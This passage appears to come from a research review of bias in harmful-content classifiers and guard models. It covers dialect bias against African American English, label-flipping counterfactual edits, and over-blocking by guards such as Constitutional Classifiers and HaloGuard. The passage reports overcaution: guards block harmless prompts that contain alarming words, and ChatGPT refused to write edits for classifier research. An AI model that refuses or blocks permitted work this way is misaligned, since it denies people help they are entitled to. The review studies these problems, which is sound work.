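When only 1% of the training set was dialect text (about 42 prompts, or eight per dialect), the gap fell to 0.12 points. It disappeared when all six varieties had equal shares. Because the total size was fixed, the balanced set included only about one version of each prompt on average, so the result supports balancing dialects in the training data but does little to show whether training on matched pairs adds anything.

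Kim and colleagues also tested two remedies for scarce dialect text. Group-balanced sampling draws each training batch so that all twelve groups appear equally often on average, so the few dialect prompts recur many times. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses the same sampling but also changes the training objective to minimise the loss on whichever group is doing worst. With 0.5% dialect text, sampling alone reduced the gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points, and the worst-group loss reduced it by a further 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced exposure accounts for most of the reduction.

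The model learned the dialects in some of the ten runs and failed badly in others, so the standard deviations are larger than the gaps. If the runs are independent, the 2.2-point difference between ordinary training and balanced sampling has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Sampling may have helped, but chance could also explain the improvement. At 1% dialect and above, there was almost no gap left to reduce.

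### What the retrained filter may have learned

An accuracy of nearly 100% is suspicious for a safety classifier. NSFW-T itself missed more than a quarter of the same harmful prompts in SAE. Kim and colleagues attribute the high scores to a real separation between safe and unsafe concepts. They checked that no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, which rules out simple memorisation, but the classifier could still be relying on superficial differences between safe and unsafe prompts.

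The harmful prompts shown in the paper are descriptions in ordinary sentences, such as one that begins "A thief moves through a dark alley". For the harmless prompts, the instructions asked GPT-5.4 for comma-separated keywords, including photographic terms like "35mm lens" and "8k". A classifier could score very well by learning that lists of keywords about cameras are harmless.

Prompt format could also explain the false-positive gap, without any penalty for dialect. GPT-5.4 often loosened the keyword lists when it translated them into AAE. For example, "Young boy midair on skateboard" became "Young boy up in the air on his skateboard". Translation therefore makes the harmless prompts look more like the harmful ones, which keep their format. A classifier that relied on format would flag more harmless prompts in dialect and catch the harmful prompts as before, which is the pattern Kim and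 colleagues found. Rewriting the harmless keyword lists as SAE sentences would test this. If the SAE-only classifier flagged those too, the problem would be format.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect text in both the training and test sets, following the same example translations. Eight prompts per dialect may be enough to learn GPT-5.4's imitation of Jamaican English but not Jamaicans' own writing.

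Balancing helped much less in an experiment with real tweets. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, used the same collection of tweets as Zhou and colleagues to train a classifier on equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, with the same mix of labels in each dialect. It still recognised normal AAE tweets as normal 20 percentage points less often than normal SAE tweets. One likely reason is that the tweets' labels, unlike those of the image prompts, came from people who had read the text in dialect.

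### Hiding the dialect or teaching it

Iftimie and Zinn then tried to remove dialect information from the classifier's internal representation. They trained a second network to guess a tweet's dialect from that representation and penalised the classifier when the guess was right. This had almost no effect on false positives when the training data kept the original mix of labels, with more abusive examples in AAE, although the second network's accuracy fell from 83% to under 35% in most runs. When they equalised the labels across dialects first, the 20-point difference shrank to 13.5 or 15 points, depending on the version of the method. Overall accuracy fell from 77.7% to 77.0% or 74.9%, and the classifier flagged more harmless SAE tweets, so the difference shrank partly because the classifier did worse on SAE.

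Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, taught the classifier to recognise African American English instead of removing dialect cues. They expected that a model that could recognise the dialect would be less likely to mistake it for offensiveness. They used about 45,000 posts from online communities, labelled for five properties, including whether the post is offensive, whether the offence is intentional and whether the post is lewd. One network reads the post, and a separate output layer predicts each property. An additional output layer detects dialect, and the developer can drop it after training.

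When the network learned to detect dialect alongside offensiveness, its false-positive rate for offensiveness on AAE posts fell from 37.2% to 35.4%. The rate on other posts stayed at about 19%. Learning all five properties without dialect detection lowered the AAE rate further, to 33.1%, and adding dialect detection to those five raised it to 35.3%. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from learning several related judgements at once. Dialect detection helped more on some other properties, such as whether an author belongs to the group the post is about, but there too the five properties alone were at least as good on overall F1.

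The dialect labels are also noisy. Spliethöver and colleagues had no human dialect labels for these posts, so they labelled them with a detector trained on tweets. On a balanced test, the detector identified 74% of AAE tweets and wrongly labelled 19% of the others as AAE. If one post in ten were in AAE, only about 30% of the posts labelled AAE would actually be in the dialect. These errors make both the training signal and the comparison between groups less reliable.

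A more basic limit is that Spliethöver and colleagues assume the offensiveness labels are unbiased, though they concede that they may not be. People in Sap and colleagues' experiment judged tweets more leniently when they were told the dialect, but a classifier can learn that leniency only if the labels reflect it. If the labels are too harsh on AAE, modeling the dialect better could even help the classifier reproduce the error.

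### How well language models write AAE

Rewriting harmless SAE text into AAE could avoid the mislabelled tweets, but it requires a rewriter that can write AAE. In Deas and colleagues' study, AAE speakers rated the models' AAE as less human-like and less true to the dialect than the models' SAE, except for the model the researchers had fine-tuned on the task.

Language models can use dialect features much more or much less often than real speakers do. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write interviews in the voice of African American speakers, and counted grammatical features in these and in real interviews. The real speakers used "ain't" in 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Gemma 2 used it in 254 and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. Negative concord, as in "I don't never have no problems",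 occurred in 515 of every 10,000 real sentences, but in 188 of Gemma's, 231 of Llama 3's and 23 of GPT-4o-mini's.

Such mismatches matter for training because a classifier learns from how often each feature appears with each label. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the classifier could still penalise the parts of the dialect that were not rewritten. If the harmless copies often use "ain't" but rarely use negative concord, and negative concord in the collected tweets mostly comes with toxic labels, the classifier will learn not to penalise "ain't" but will still penalise negative concord. The models in this comparison were writing freely, and a model that translates a given text might do better.

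*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how six open-weight models continue real tweets. The researchers split each tweet in two and compared the probabilities each model gave the AAE ending and its SAE translation. All six gave the SAE ending a higher probability, even after an AAE beginning. This preference was strongest for negative concord and similar sentence patterns, which fits the shortfall that Dunlap and McCoy found. Probability is an imperfect measure here because any unusual spelling lowers it. Results were more mixed when the models had to choose between the two endings. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose SAE 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose about evenly, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time on one sample of tweets and 43% on another.

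Models can recognise AAE much better than they write it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had models look for five grammatical features in interview excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning averaged an F1 score of 0.91 against a linguist's annotations. When it had to continue the same conversations, it used less AAE than both the human speakers and the two other model set-ups. A developer might therefore do better to use such a model to check rewrites than to write them.

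Some of the evidence is positive. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), people judged language models' AAE to be about as good as a human baseline and, on average, neither offensive nor mocking, though they sometimes thought it had more AAE features than the human texts. These judgments are compatible with the frequency counts, because a single text with a few extra features can easily seem plausible to a reader, while a classifier trained on thousands of such texts can learn the excess. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers compared continuations and found 35% of the ordinary ones exaggerated, compared with 5% of those generated after the researchers shifted the models' internal activations toward AAE. That method might also improve rewrites.

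How much the flaws in synthetic dialect matter depends on whether training on it carries over to dialect that people write. Deas and colleagues describe an experiment by Caleb Ziems and others in which a model did worse on human-written AAE unless it had been fine-tuned on AAE generated by a program. The tasks tested general language understanding rather than harmful-content classification, but the result suggests that synthetic dialect can be useful for training. However, De Timmerman and colleagues cite a reasoning test in which human-written AAE hurt models' performance considerably more than rule-based AAE did. A classifier that passes a test on synthetic AAE may therefore still fail on human-written AAE.

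### SAE as the yardstick

Translating AAE into SAE is a political problem as well as a technical one, because it can imply that SAE is the proper version of the language and AAE a deviation from it. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "standard" and call SAE "white-aligned English". Deas and colleagues similarly prefer "White Mainstream English".

The objection is strongest against systems that translate what people write before processing it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that this erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it. Kim and colleagues propose a related approach, an adapter that moves a model's internal representation of dialect text toward that of SAE. Speakers would never see the change, but the model would still be making their dialect more like SAE.

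Label correction is easier to defend because the classifier trains on the AAE tweet as its author wrote it. The method compares the tweet with an SAE version because annotators label SAE more reliably, which doesn't make SAE the better dialect.

Still, a tweet's label is corrected only if its SAE translation sounds harmless, and some AAE has no SAE equivalent. Deas and colleagues' annotators could not write SAE counterparts for some texts, apparently 26 of 372. Translation also easily loses the meanings some words have in AAE. In one sentence, GPT-4 took a form of the N-word to refer to another person when it most likely meant the speaker. A mistake like that could leave a harmless tweet labeled toxic.

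Zhou and colleagues strongly warn against using their method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training. They recommend translations by people and annotation by AAE speakers or experts. Re-annotation seems feasible by their figures, since only the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic need to be checked again. At three judgements per tweet, that is about 25,000 judgements, and it requires no SAE versions of the tweets.

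## Training experiments that keep the topic and reverse the harm

Three studies led by the computational social scientist Indira Sen train classifiers on sexist and hateful posts rewritten to flip their labels. The studies share most of their training data. They find that the same edits improve a classifier on one measure and worsen it on another.

### Better scores on unfamiliar data

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) used two English datasets that already included human edits. For sexism, crowdworkers had rewritten sexist texts as non-sexist ones, for example changing "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", but nobody had rewritten non-sexist texts as sexist ones. For hate speech, expert annotators had edited hateful posts into harmless ones and harmless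 posts into hateful ones.

They trained BERT and a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight. Each comparison used two training sets of equal size. One contained only original texts, and the other replaced some of the originals with edited texts (half of the data for hate speech, a quarter for sexism). The tests used unedited texts, some from the same collection and some from another source (3,436 tweets from a sexism-detection competition and 3,000 from a hate-speech competition). The table shows F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless labels.

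| Task and classifier | Same source, originals only | Same source, with edits | New source, originals only | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Training on the edited texts lowered every score on data from the original source and raised every score on data from the new one. On the new source, BERT gained ten points on sexism but only three on hate speech, where the classifier trained on unedited texts lost the most when tested outside its own collection.

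Training on edits didn't make the classifiers more robust to rewording. When a program replaced words with synonyms, BERT's score on hate speech fell from 0.93 to 0.85 if it had trained on edits, and from 0.98 to 0.96 if it hadn't. The edits seem to have hindered BERT in this case, though Sen and colleagues conclude that edits neither help nor hinder on such tests.

### What the classifiers learned from the edits

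To see where the gains came from, Sen and colleagues looked at the words logistic regression weighted most heavily. After training on the original texts, the top 20 words for sexism included "football", an artifact of how the data were collected. After training on the edited texts, the lists contained more gendered words for sexism and more identity slurs for hate speech. They call these core features, meaning words that are part of what they want to detect, and consider the shift an improvement.

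But a gendered word is also an identity term, and most sentences that mention women aren't sexist. By Dixon and colleagues' standard, a classifier that scores a comment higher because it contains "women" is biased. Sen and colleagues noted in 2021 that giving such words more weight could cause more errors on harmless posts, such as people's reports of the hate they have received.

They also used word lists to sort the edits automatically into two kinds, which was correct for 89 of 100 sampled pairs. A construct-driven edit changes the words most closely tied to the harm, which they took to be gendered words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. A construct-agnostic edit uses a more general device, such as adding a negation. A gendered word changed in 79% of the sexism edits. An identity term changed in only 23% of the hate-speech edits, while an emotional word changed in 55%. When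 edits made up 10% to 20% of the training data, construct-driven edits gave the best out-of-domain scores for sexism, and an even mixture of the two kinds gave the best scores for hate speech.

The test data may explain this difference. In the sexism competition, 72% of the sexist tweets contained a gendered word, compared with 58% of the others. A classifier that relies on gendered words will therefore do somewhat better on the new source, even though the cue is weak. In the hate-speech competition, about half of both the hateful and the harmless tweets contained an identity term, so relying on identity terms did not help.

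### More false positives on harmless mentions

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for the expected side effect. They trained the same kinds of classifier on the same collections and ran them on the competition tweets that contained a gendered word or an identity term. They also ran them on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test sentences covering 29 difficult situations, such as harmless words that look like slurs. For sexism they used only the 509 HateCheck sentences about women. Each table cell gives the result for originals only, then the result with edits.

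| Test and classifier | F1 | False-positive rate (%) | False-negative rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets, BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| Sexism, tweets, logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 19 → 29 | 71 → 56 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 32 → 60 | 65 → 32 |
| Hate speech, tweets, BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
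| Hate speech, tweets, logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 12 → 31 | 93 → 53 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck, BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck, logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 45 → 50 | 47 → 28 |

F1 rose in all eight comparisons, and the false-positive rate rose in seven. For sexist tweets, BERT's false-positive rate more than doubled. Part of that increase may come from the label mix, since 44% of the original sexism texts are sexist, compared with 50% of the training set with edits. On the familiar source, BERT's false-positive rate on texts with gendered words also rose, from 21% to 41%, and its F1 fell.

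In the one exception, BERT trained on hate-speech edits flagged fewer harmless HateCheck sentences. Sen and colleagues found that many of the sentences it newly got right were positive about a minority, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Edits that turn hostile words into friendly ones are useful training data for sentences like this, and more than half of the hate-speech edits changed an emotional word. Another possible reason is that people wrote both the training posts and HateCheck for research, and Bertie Vidgen worked on both. On real tweets, the same classifier's false-positive rate rose.

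### Why deleting the group name backfires

The two sentences in the sports commentary pair differ only in "Females" and "AI". To give them opposite labels, a classifier has to treat "Females" as a sign of sexism, at least in that kind of sentence. That is correct for this pair but wrong for "Females commentate on sport", which the training data may not contain.

Suppose a training set has 500 sexist and 500 harmless texts, and 400 of the sexist texts and 300 of the harmless ones contain a gendered word. The developer replaces half of the harmless texts with edited versions of randomly chosen sexist ones.

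| Harmless half of the training set | Sexist share with a gendered word | Sexist share without one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 originals | 400 of 700 = 0.57 | 100 of 300 = 0.33 |
| 250 originals, 250 edits that delete the gendered word | 400 of 550 = 0.73 | 100 of 450 = 0.22 |
| 250 originals, 250 edits that keep it | 400 of 750 = 0.53 | 100 of 250 = 0.40 |
| 250 originals, 125 edits of each kind | 400 of 650 = 0.62 | 100 of 350 = 0.29 |

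Deleting the gendered word doubles the gap between the two shares, from 0.24 to 0.51. Edits that keep it, such as changing "should not" to "should", roughly halve the gap. In this example, mixing both kinds of edit gives a gap of 0.33, which is better than deletion alone but worse than no edits.

Experiments that separate the kinds of edit roughly follow this pattern. Sen and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 20% of the examples were construct-driven edits, construct-agnostic edits or an equal mixture of the two. On HateCheck, classifiers trained with construct-driven edits had the highest false-positive rates for both tasks. The mixture lowered the rate for hate speech without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on the competition tweets.

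Exact figures are available only for the familiar source. On texts with gendered words, logistic regression had a false-positive rate of 35% with construct-driven edits, 25% with the mixture and 23% with construct-agnostic edits, compared with 24% for originals only. For BERT the rates were 29%, 25% and 27%, compared with 21% for originals only. The mixture removed nearly all of the false positives that construct-driven edits had added in logistic regression, but only about half of them in BERT.

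### How F1 and false positives can rise together

F1 can go up because the classifier gets better at telling harmful from harmless texts or because it flags more of everything. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches roughly separates the two. A classifier that flags at random scores zero on this measure.

On the sexism tweets, this difference rose from 20 points (36% caught, 16% wrongly flagged) to 30 points (67% and 37%), so the edits improved the classifier there as well as making it flag more. On the HateCheck sentences about women, BERT's difference was 11 points without edits and 10 with them. Its F1 still rose from 0.49 to 0.53, because 73% of those sentences are sexist and a classifier that flags more sentences will catch more of them.

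Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common sexism is. About half of the competition tweets are sexist, but ordinary posts contain far less abuse. Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts with gendered words, 200 of them sexist, and BERT's error rates on the tweets hold. Trained without the edits, BERT catches 72 sexist posts and wrongly flags 1,568 harmless ones. Trained with them, it catches 134 and wrongly flags 3,626. It therefore flags about 33 more harmless posts for each additional sexist post it catches. A site could raise its threshold to reduce false positives, but Sen and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain.

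### People and language models as editors

Human edits are slow and expensive, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, used three language models to edit the same two collections. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2, produces variations of a sentence, such as a negated one, but is not told which label the developer wants to change. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, received instructions similar to the crowdworkers'.

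They trained a RoBERTa classifier on equal amounts of data in each condition and tested it on HateCheck and several other sources, three for sexism and four for hate speech. For hate speech, training on human edits gave the best average out-of-domain F1, with ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a random mixture of edits from people, ChatGPT, Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did best. Edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 alone did poorly on both tasks.

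ChatGPT often did even better when asked to label the test texts directly, without training on the collections. It did much worse on a 2023 sexism dataset, so its training data may have included the older test sets.

The editors worked very differently, as the averages below show. Similarity compares the embeddings of the edit and the original, and 1 means identical.

| Editor | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
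|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Sen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT changes too much and that the other two models change too little. For sexism, though, Flan-T5 changed about as many words as people did, but often the wrong ones. For example, it replaced "more" with "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which left a generalisation about the sexes.

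### Edits that fail to change the label

The training data assumed that every edit had reversed the original text's label. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per model and task without seeing the originals. The label hadn't changed in 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits. ChatGPT left the label unchanged in 14% and 42% of cases, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 averaged about 79% and 84%.

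A quarter of the sexism training set consisted of edits labelled harmless. If these rates hold for all the edits, about 28% of the sexist texts in the set would carry that label with Polyjuice or Flan-T5 as the editor, and about 7% with ChatGPT. The human edits had fewer such errors because the people who collected them had removed the invalid ones. Sen and colleagues chose not to check the models' edits, since avoiding that labour is one reason to automate, so their comparison is partly between checked and unchecked data.

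Some of ChatGPT's failures on hate speech came from its refusals. When asked to make a harmless post hateful, it sometimes replied that it couldn't write hate speech. Sen and colleagues filtered out its standard refusals, but others entered the training data as examples of hate.

### Usable information in a single example

To find out which edits made good training examples, Sen and colleagues used a measure that Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta published in 2022. It shows how much a text helps a given kind of classifier to predict the text's assigned label. For a text x with label y,

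usable information = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | blank)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives the label when it has the text, and p(y | blank) is the probability from a classifier that gets no text and uses only how common each label is. If half of the texts are harmful, the second probability is 0.5. A text whose label gets a probability of 0.95 from the first classifier scores 0.93, and one whose label gets 0.05 scores −3.3. A negative score means the label is less probable with the text than without it.

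Most of the lowest-scoring edits had wrong labels. The sentence about risk-taking scored −1.91, so the classifier gave the label "non-sexist" a probability of about 13%. One of ChatGPT's refusals, labelled as hate, scored −4.38, a probability of about 2%. A developer could use such scores to decide which edits a person should check first, though a correctly labelled text can also score low because it is unusual.

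The measure also supports the out-of-domain results. Averaged over the new sources, usable information was negative for classifiers trained only on originals (−0.05 for sexism and −0.19 for hate speech), so the text did not help them on average. With a mix of human and automatic edits in the training data, the averages rose to 0.10 and 0.17.

High scores are a worse guide to quality. ChatGPT wrote the five highest-scoring hateful edits, and all of them contained the word "filthy". Its hate-speech edits scored higher than comparable human ones, but training on the human ones produced better classifiers. For sexism, edits that deleted a gendered word scored 0.14 higher than other edits, after allowing for the editor and the amount of change, and edits that added one scored 0.25 lower. A developer who kept only the high-scoring edits would therefore keep many that lead a classifier to treat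 gendered words as signs of sexism. Sen and colleagues warn that effective edits tend to strengthen the link between identity terms and the harmful label.

### Newer models and other ways of editing

Later work suggests that automatic edits can match human ones, at least on overall scores. In *AI and Content Moderation for Online Hate Speech*, Younus describes work with Muhammad Atif Qureshi and Simon Caton that used language models only to turn hateful texts into harmless ones. A mixture of edits from Polyjuice and ChatGPT outperformed human edits. One reason Younus gives is that people who make minimal edits often leave some of the offence in the text. Editing in this direction also avoids the refusals that spoiled some of ChatGPT's hateful examples.

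*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to edit the same sexism collection. On statements from another source, a classifier trained on the originals was 81.0% accurate, one trained with human edits 83.1%, and one trained with GPT-4o-mini's edits 83.4%. On a test of human-edited texts, they scored 49.2%, 91.8% and 88.5% respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the editor, because the GPT-4o-mini version also had an extra training objective. This objective made the classifier's representation of each text more like that of a copy with some unimportant words blanked out, and less like that of the edit with the opposite label.

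Even Flan-T5 can produce useful edits if a program checks them. In *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) steered Flan-T5 towards the desired label and accepted only edits that stayed close enough in meaning to the original. Classifiers trained with these edits had the best F1 on two of three test sets, and in some cases did better than those trained on edits from GPT-4o-mini.

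Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) extended the idea to memes in *Labels or Input?*. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite hateful captions as neutral ones and an image model to rebuild the memes, producing 2,479 harmless copies. They made no hateful copies because they didn't want to create more hate. Adding the harmless memes to the training data raised F1 for nine of ten classifiers but changed accuracy by less than two points in most cases. RoBERTa, which sees only the caption, rose from 47.2 to 52.5 in F1, while its accuracy fell from 58.9% to 57.1%. Of 200 copies that people inspected, seven had no caption, and another no longer showed the disability of the person in the original picture.

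Published experiments that edit harmful content seem to have used no model newer than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edits repeatedly, which raises the share of edits that reverse the label, but its tests include sentence-pair inference and apparently not harmful content. *PersonaHate* (2026) has language models write new hate speech in the voices of different personas, so its texts have no originals to compare them with.

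None of these newer experiments reports false-positive rates on harmless mentions of women or minorities. A better editor may not lower these rates, because the edits that raised them in 2022 were written by people and mostly had correct labels. It would probably help more to tell the editor to keep the group's name and change what the sentence says about the group. Some developers of guard models already do something similar for dangerous topics.

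## Guard-model developers' reports on paired prompts

For a guard model, the misleading cue is usually a dangerous topic. A guard that treats the word "malware" as proof of harm may block a security engineer who wants to patch a flaw, and one that does the same with "overdose" or "suicide" may block nurses and reporters. This error, called over-blocking or, in many papers, over-refusal, can happen very often even in a guard that catches nearly every harmful request.

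The usual test for over-blocking is XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A guard that reacts to the word "bomb" blocks this question, even though it is about passing an exam.

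### Anthropic's list of harmless topics

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's language model Claude for help with chemical weapons. The researchers wrote a list of harmful topics, such as buying restricted chemicals, and a list of harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model then generated training prompts and responses from these lists.

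The harmless list covers ordinary chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry (which this classifier isn't meant to catch), and everyday requests. Some everyday entries echo the wording of the harmful list. For example, the harmful list includes scaling up production of restricted chemicals and developing release systems for a weapon, while the harmless list includes scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. These entries work like label-flipping rewrites applied to topics instead of individual prompts.

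Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, while keeping a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including the list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. They compared the classifiers at a fixed limit on false positives, so the benefit appears as better detection. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay under the limit, so it misses more attacks. Leaving out any one of the three parts also hurt performance, especially for the output classifier. These results show that harmless examples matter, but not that each one needs a harmful partner.

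Harmless examples can also be too similar to harmful ones. An automated attack generator supplied some of the training data for an early version, along with harmless questions about the same dangerous topics. The researchers left this data out of the later classifiers because the harmless questions were so close to the harmful categories that they added noise.

The early version, which covered a wider range of weapons, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The later classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The researchers had expanded the harmless list but also changed the thresholds, the amount of data and the subject matter, so the list alone can't explain the drop in refusals.

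The later classifiers still over-blocked more often on questions close to the dangerous topic. They blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related user queries that Claude would otherwise have answered. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU benchmark. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve results further.

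### How HaloGuard builds a pair

*HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware AI published in July 2026, makes the pairing systematic. The two HaloGuard models have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, which is small for a guard model, and anyone can download them.

The process starts with a written policy covering 29 harmful subjects and 17 ordinary ones, divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that also occur in legitimate requests, along with the kinds of legitimate request that a guard is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For arson with an accelerant, the shared words include "pour pattern" and "ignition point", and the requests likely to be mistaken include those about fire investigation and campfire skills.

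The developers then write a harmless twin for each harmful subcategory. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible, but has one of nine legitimate purposes: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, or etymological. Each twin lists four to six real laws, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents to refer to, and includes an instruction for the language model that writes the prompts to leave out operational detail. The software that assembles the corpus reports an error if any twin is missing.

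Next, the language model writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt. For pickpocketing, an invented pair might be:

- Harmful: "What's the easiest way to lift a wallet on a crowded train?"
- Harmless: "How many wallets do thieves lift on crowded trains each year?"

The second prompt has a statistical purpose but shares most of the first one's vocabulary.

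These pairs are less closely matched than the human-edited ones, so a guard might treat the stated purpose as a cue and learn to allow any request that mentions a court case or a newspaper. The developers try to prevent this by also disguising harmful requests as research or education and using the same disguises in both halves of a pair.

Each prompt, its paired prompt, and all their variants and translations go into the same set, whether training, validation or test. Otherwise the test set would contain prompts closely related to those in the training set, and the scores would overstate how well the guard handles unfamiliar requests.

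The finished corpus has 1,259,451 records. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary requests. The ordinary requests address a different error, in which an odd word or format causes the guard to block something unrelated to any dangerous topic.

The source pool for the corpus includes 155,769 harmless twins, but only 231,231 records are linked to a partner. If every twin had its own harmful prompt, at least 311,538 records would be linked. The one-to-one rule therefore seems to apply to subcategories, not individual prompts.

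### HaloGuard's scores

The 0.8-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival in the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen. The smaller model has a false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts.

The lead over newer rivals is smaller. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a later report from the same company, lists averages of 88.9 and 88.1 for two of them on the same benchmarks. Those averages come from another developer's published scores, so the comparison is approximate.

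HaloGuard also had an advantage on four of the benchmarks (Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest), because its developers used the training portions of the underlying datasets as style references and difficult examples. They kept the test portions out, but the guard was still trained on similar prompts with similar labels. On the other three benchmarks, it leads PolyGuard-Qwen by an average of 3.2 points, all of it from OpenAI Moderation. The two models tie on the remaining two, where both score close to 100.

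None of the seven benchmarks was made specifically to measure over-blocking. XSTest was, but the developers don't report a score on it. HaloGuard's training sources include about 21,000 records labelled as XSTest material, many times the size of the original set, so a good score would be weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar prompts.

Even the 4.3% is uncertain. The report's comparison of languages gives the same model's false-positive rate on English as 22.1%, but the text beside it gives 4.3%. The report doesn't explain the difference.

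Astroware checked 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors against its own written policy to see whether the guard or the benchmark was wrong. It concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses, for example when it labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, but accepted 97% of the false positives as real errors. The conclusion about misses favours HaloGuard and depends on Astroware's own policy, so it needs an outside check more than the one about false positives does.

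### Over-blocking in other tests

Several other groups published over-blocking results in 2026, none of them for HaloGuard. Islam and colleagues trained a guard called LR-GUARD to weigh a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt. It learned from an earlier model built on the same idea, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. *PGuard* (2026) presents a guard from Alibaba that uses the internal activity of the language model it protects. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) evaluates a guard model with 8 billion parameters alongside other defences. Two of the studies use OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

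| Guard | Harmless prompts | Share blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | Seven English benchmarks | 4.3 |
| LR-GUARD | XSTest | 4.0 |
| LR-GUARD's predecessor | XSTest | 4.8 |
| LR-GUARD | Aegis 2.0 | 40.1 |
| PGuard, best variant | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 6.1 |
| PGuard, other variants | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 13.6 to 15.4 |
| PGuard, all variants | Ordinary text requests | 3.7 to 5.1 |
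| 8B guard model | 100 matched harmless prompts | 26 |
| 8B guard model | 400 OR-Bench prompts | 35 |

The last two rows overstate the guard's effect because they also count prompts that the protected model refused by itself. Without any guard, the model refused 8% of the matched prompts, so the guard accounts for at least 18 of the 26 points.

How many harmless prompts a guard model blocks depends heavily on the test. LR-GUARD blocks ten times as many on Aegis 2.0 as on XSTest, whereas it differs from its predecessor on XSTest by only two prompts out of 250. It blocks more on Aegis 2.0 partly because it was trained on WildGuardMix, whose labels reflect a different idea of harm. But a version trained on Aegis 2.0 still blocked 16.5% of that dataset's harmless test prompts. HaloGuard's 4.3% could likewise be much higher or lower on another set of prompts.

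LR-GUARD's XSTest result also shows that a guard can do well on alarming words without HaloGuard's system of twins.

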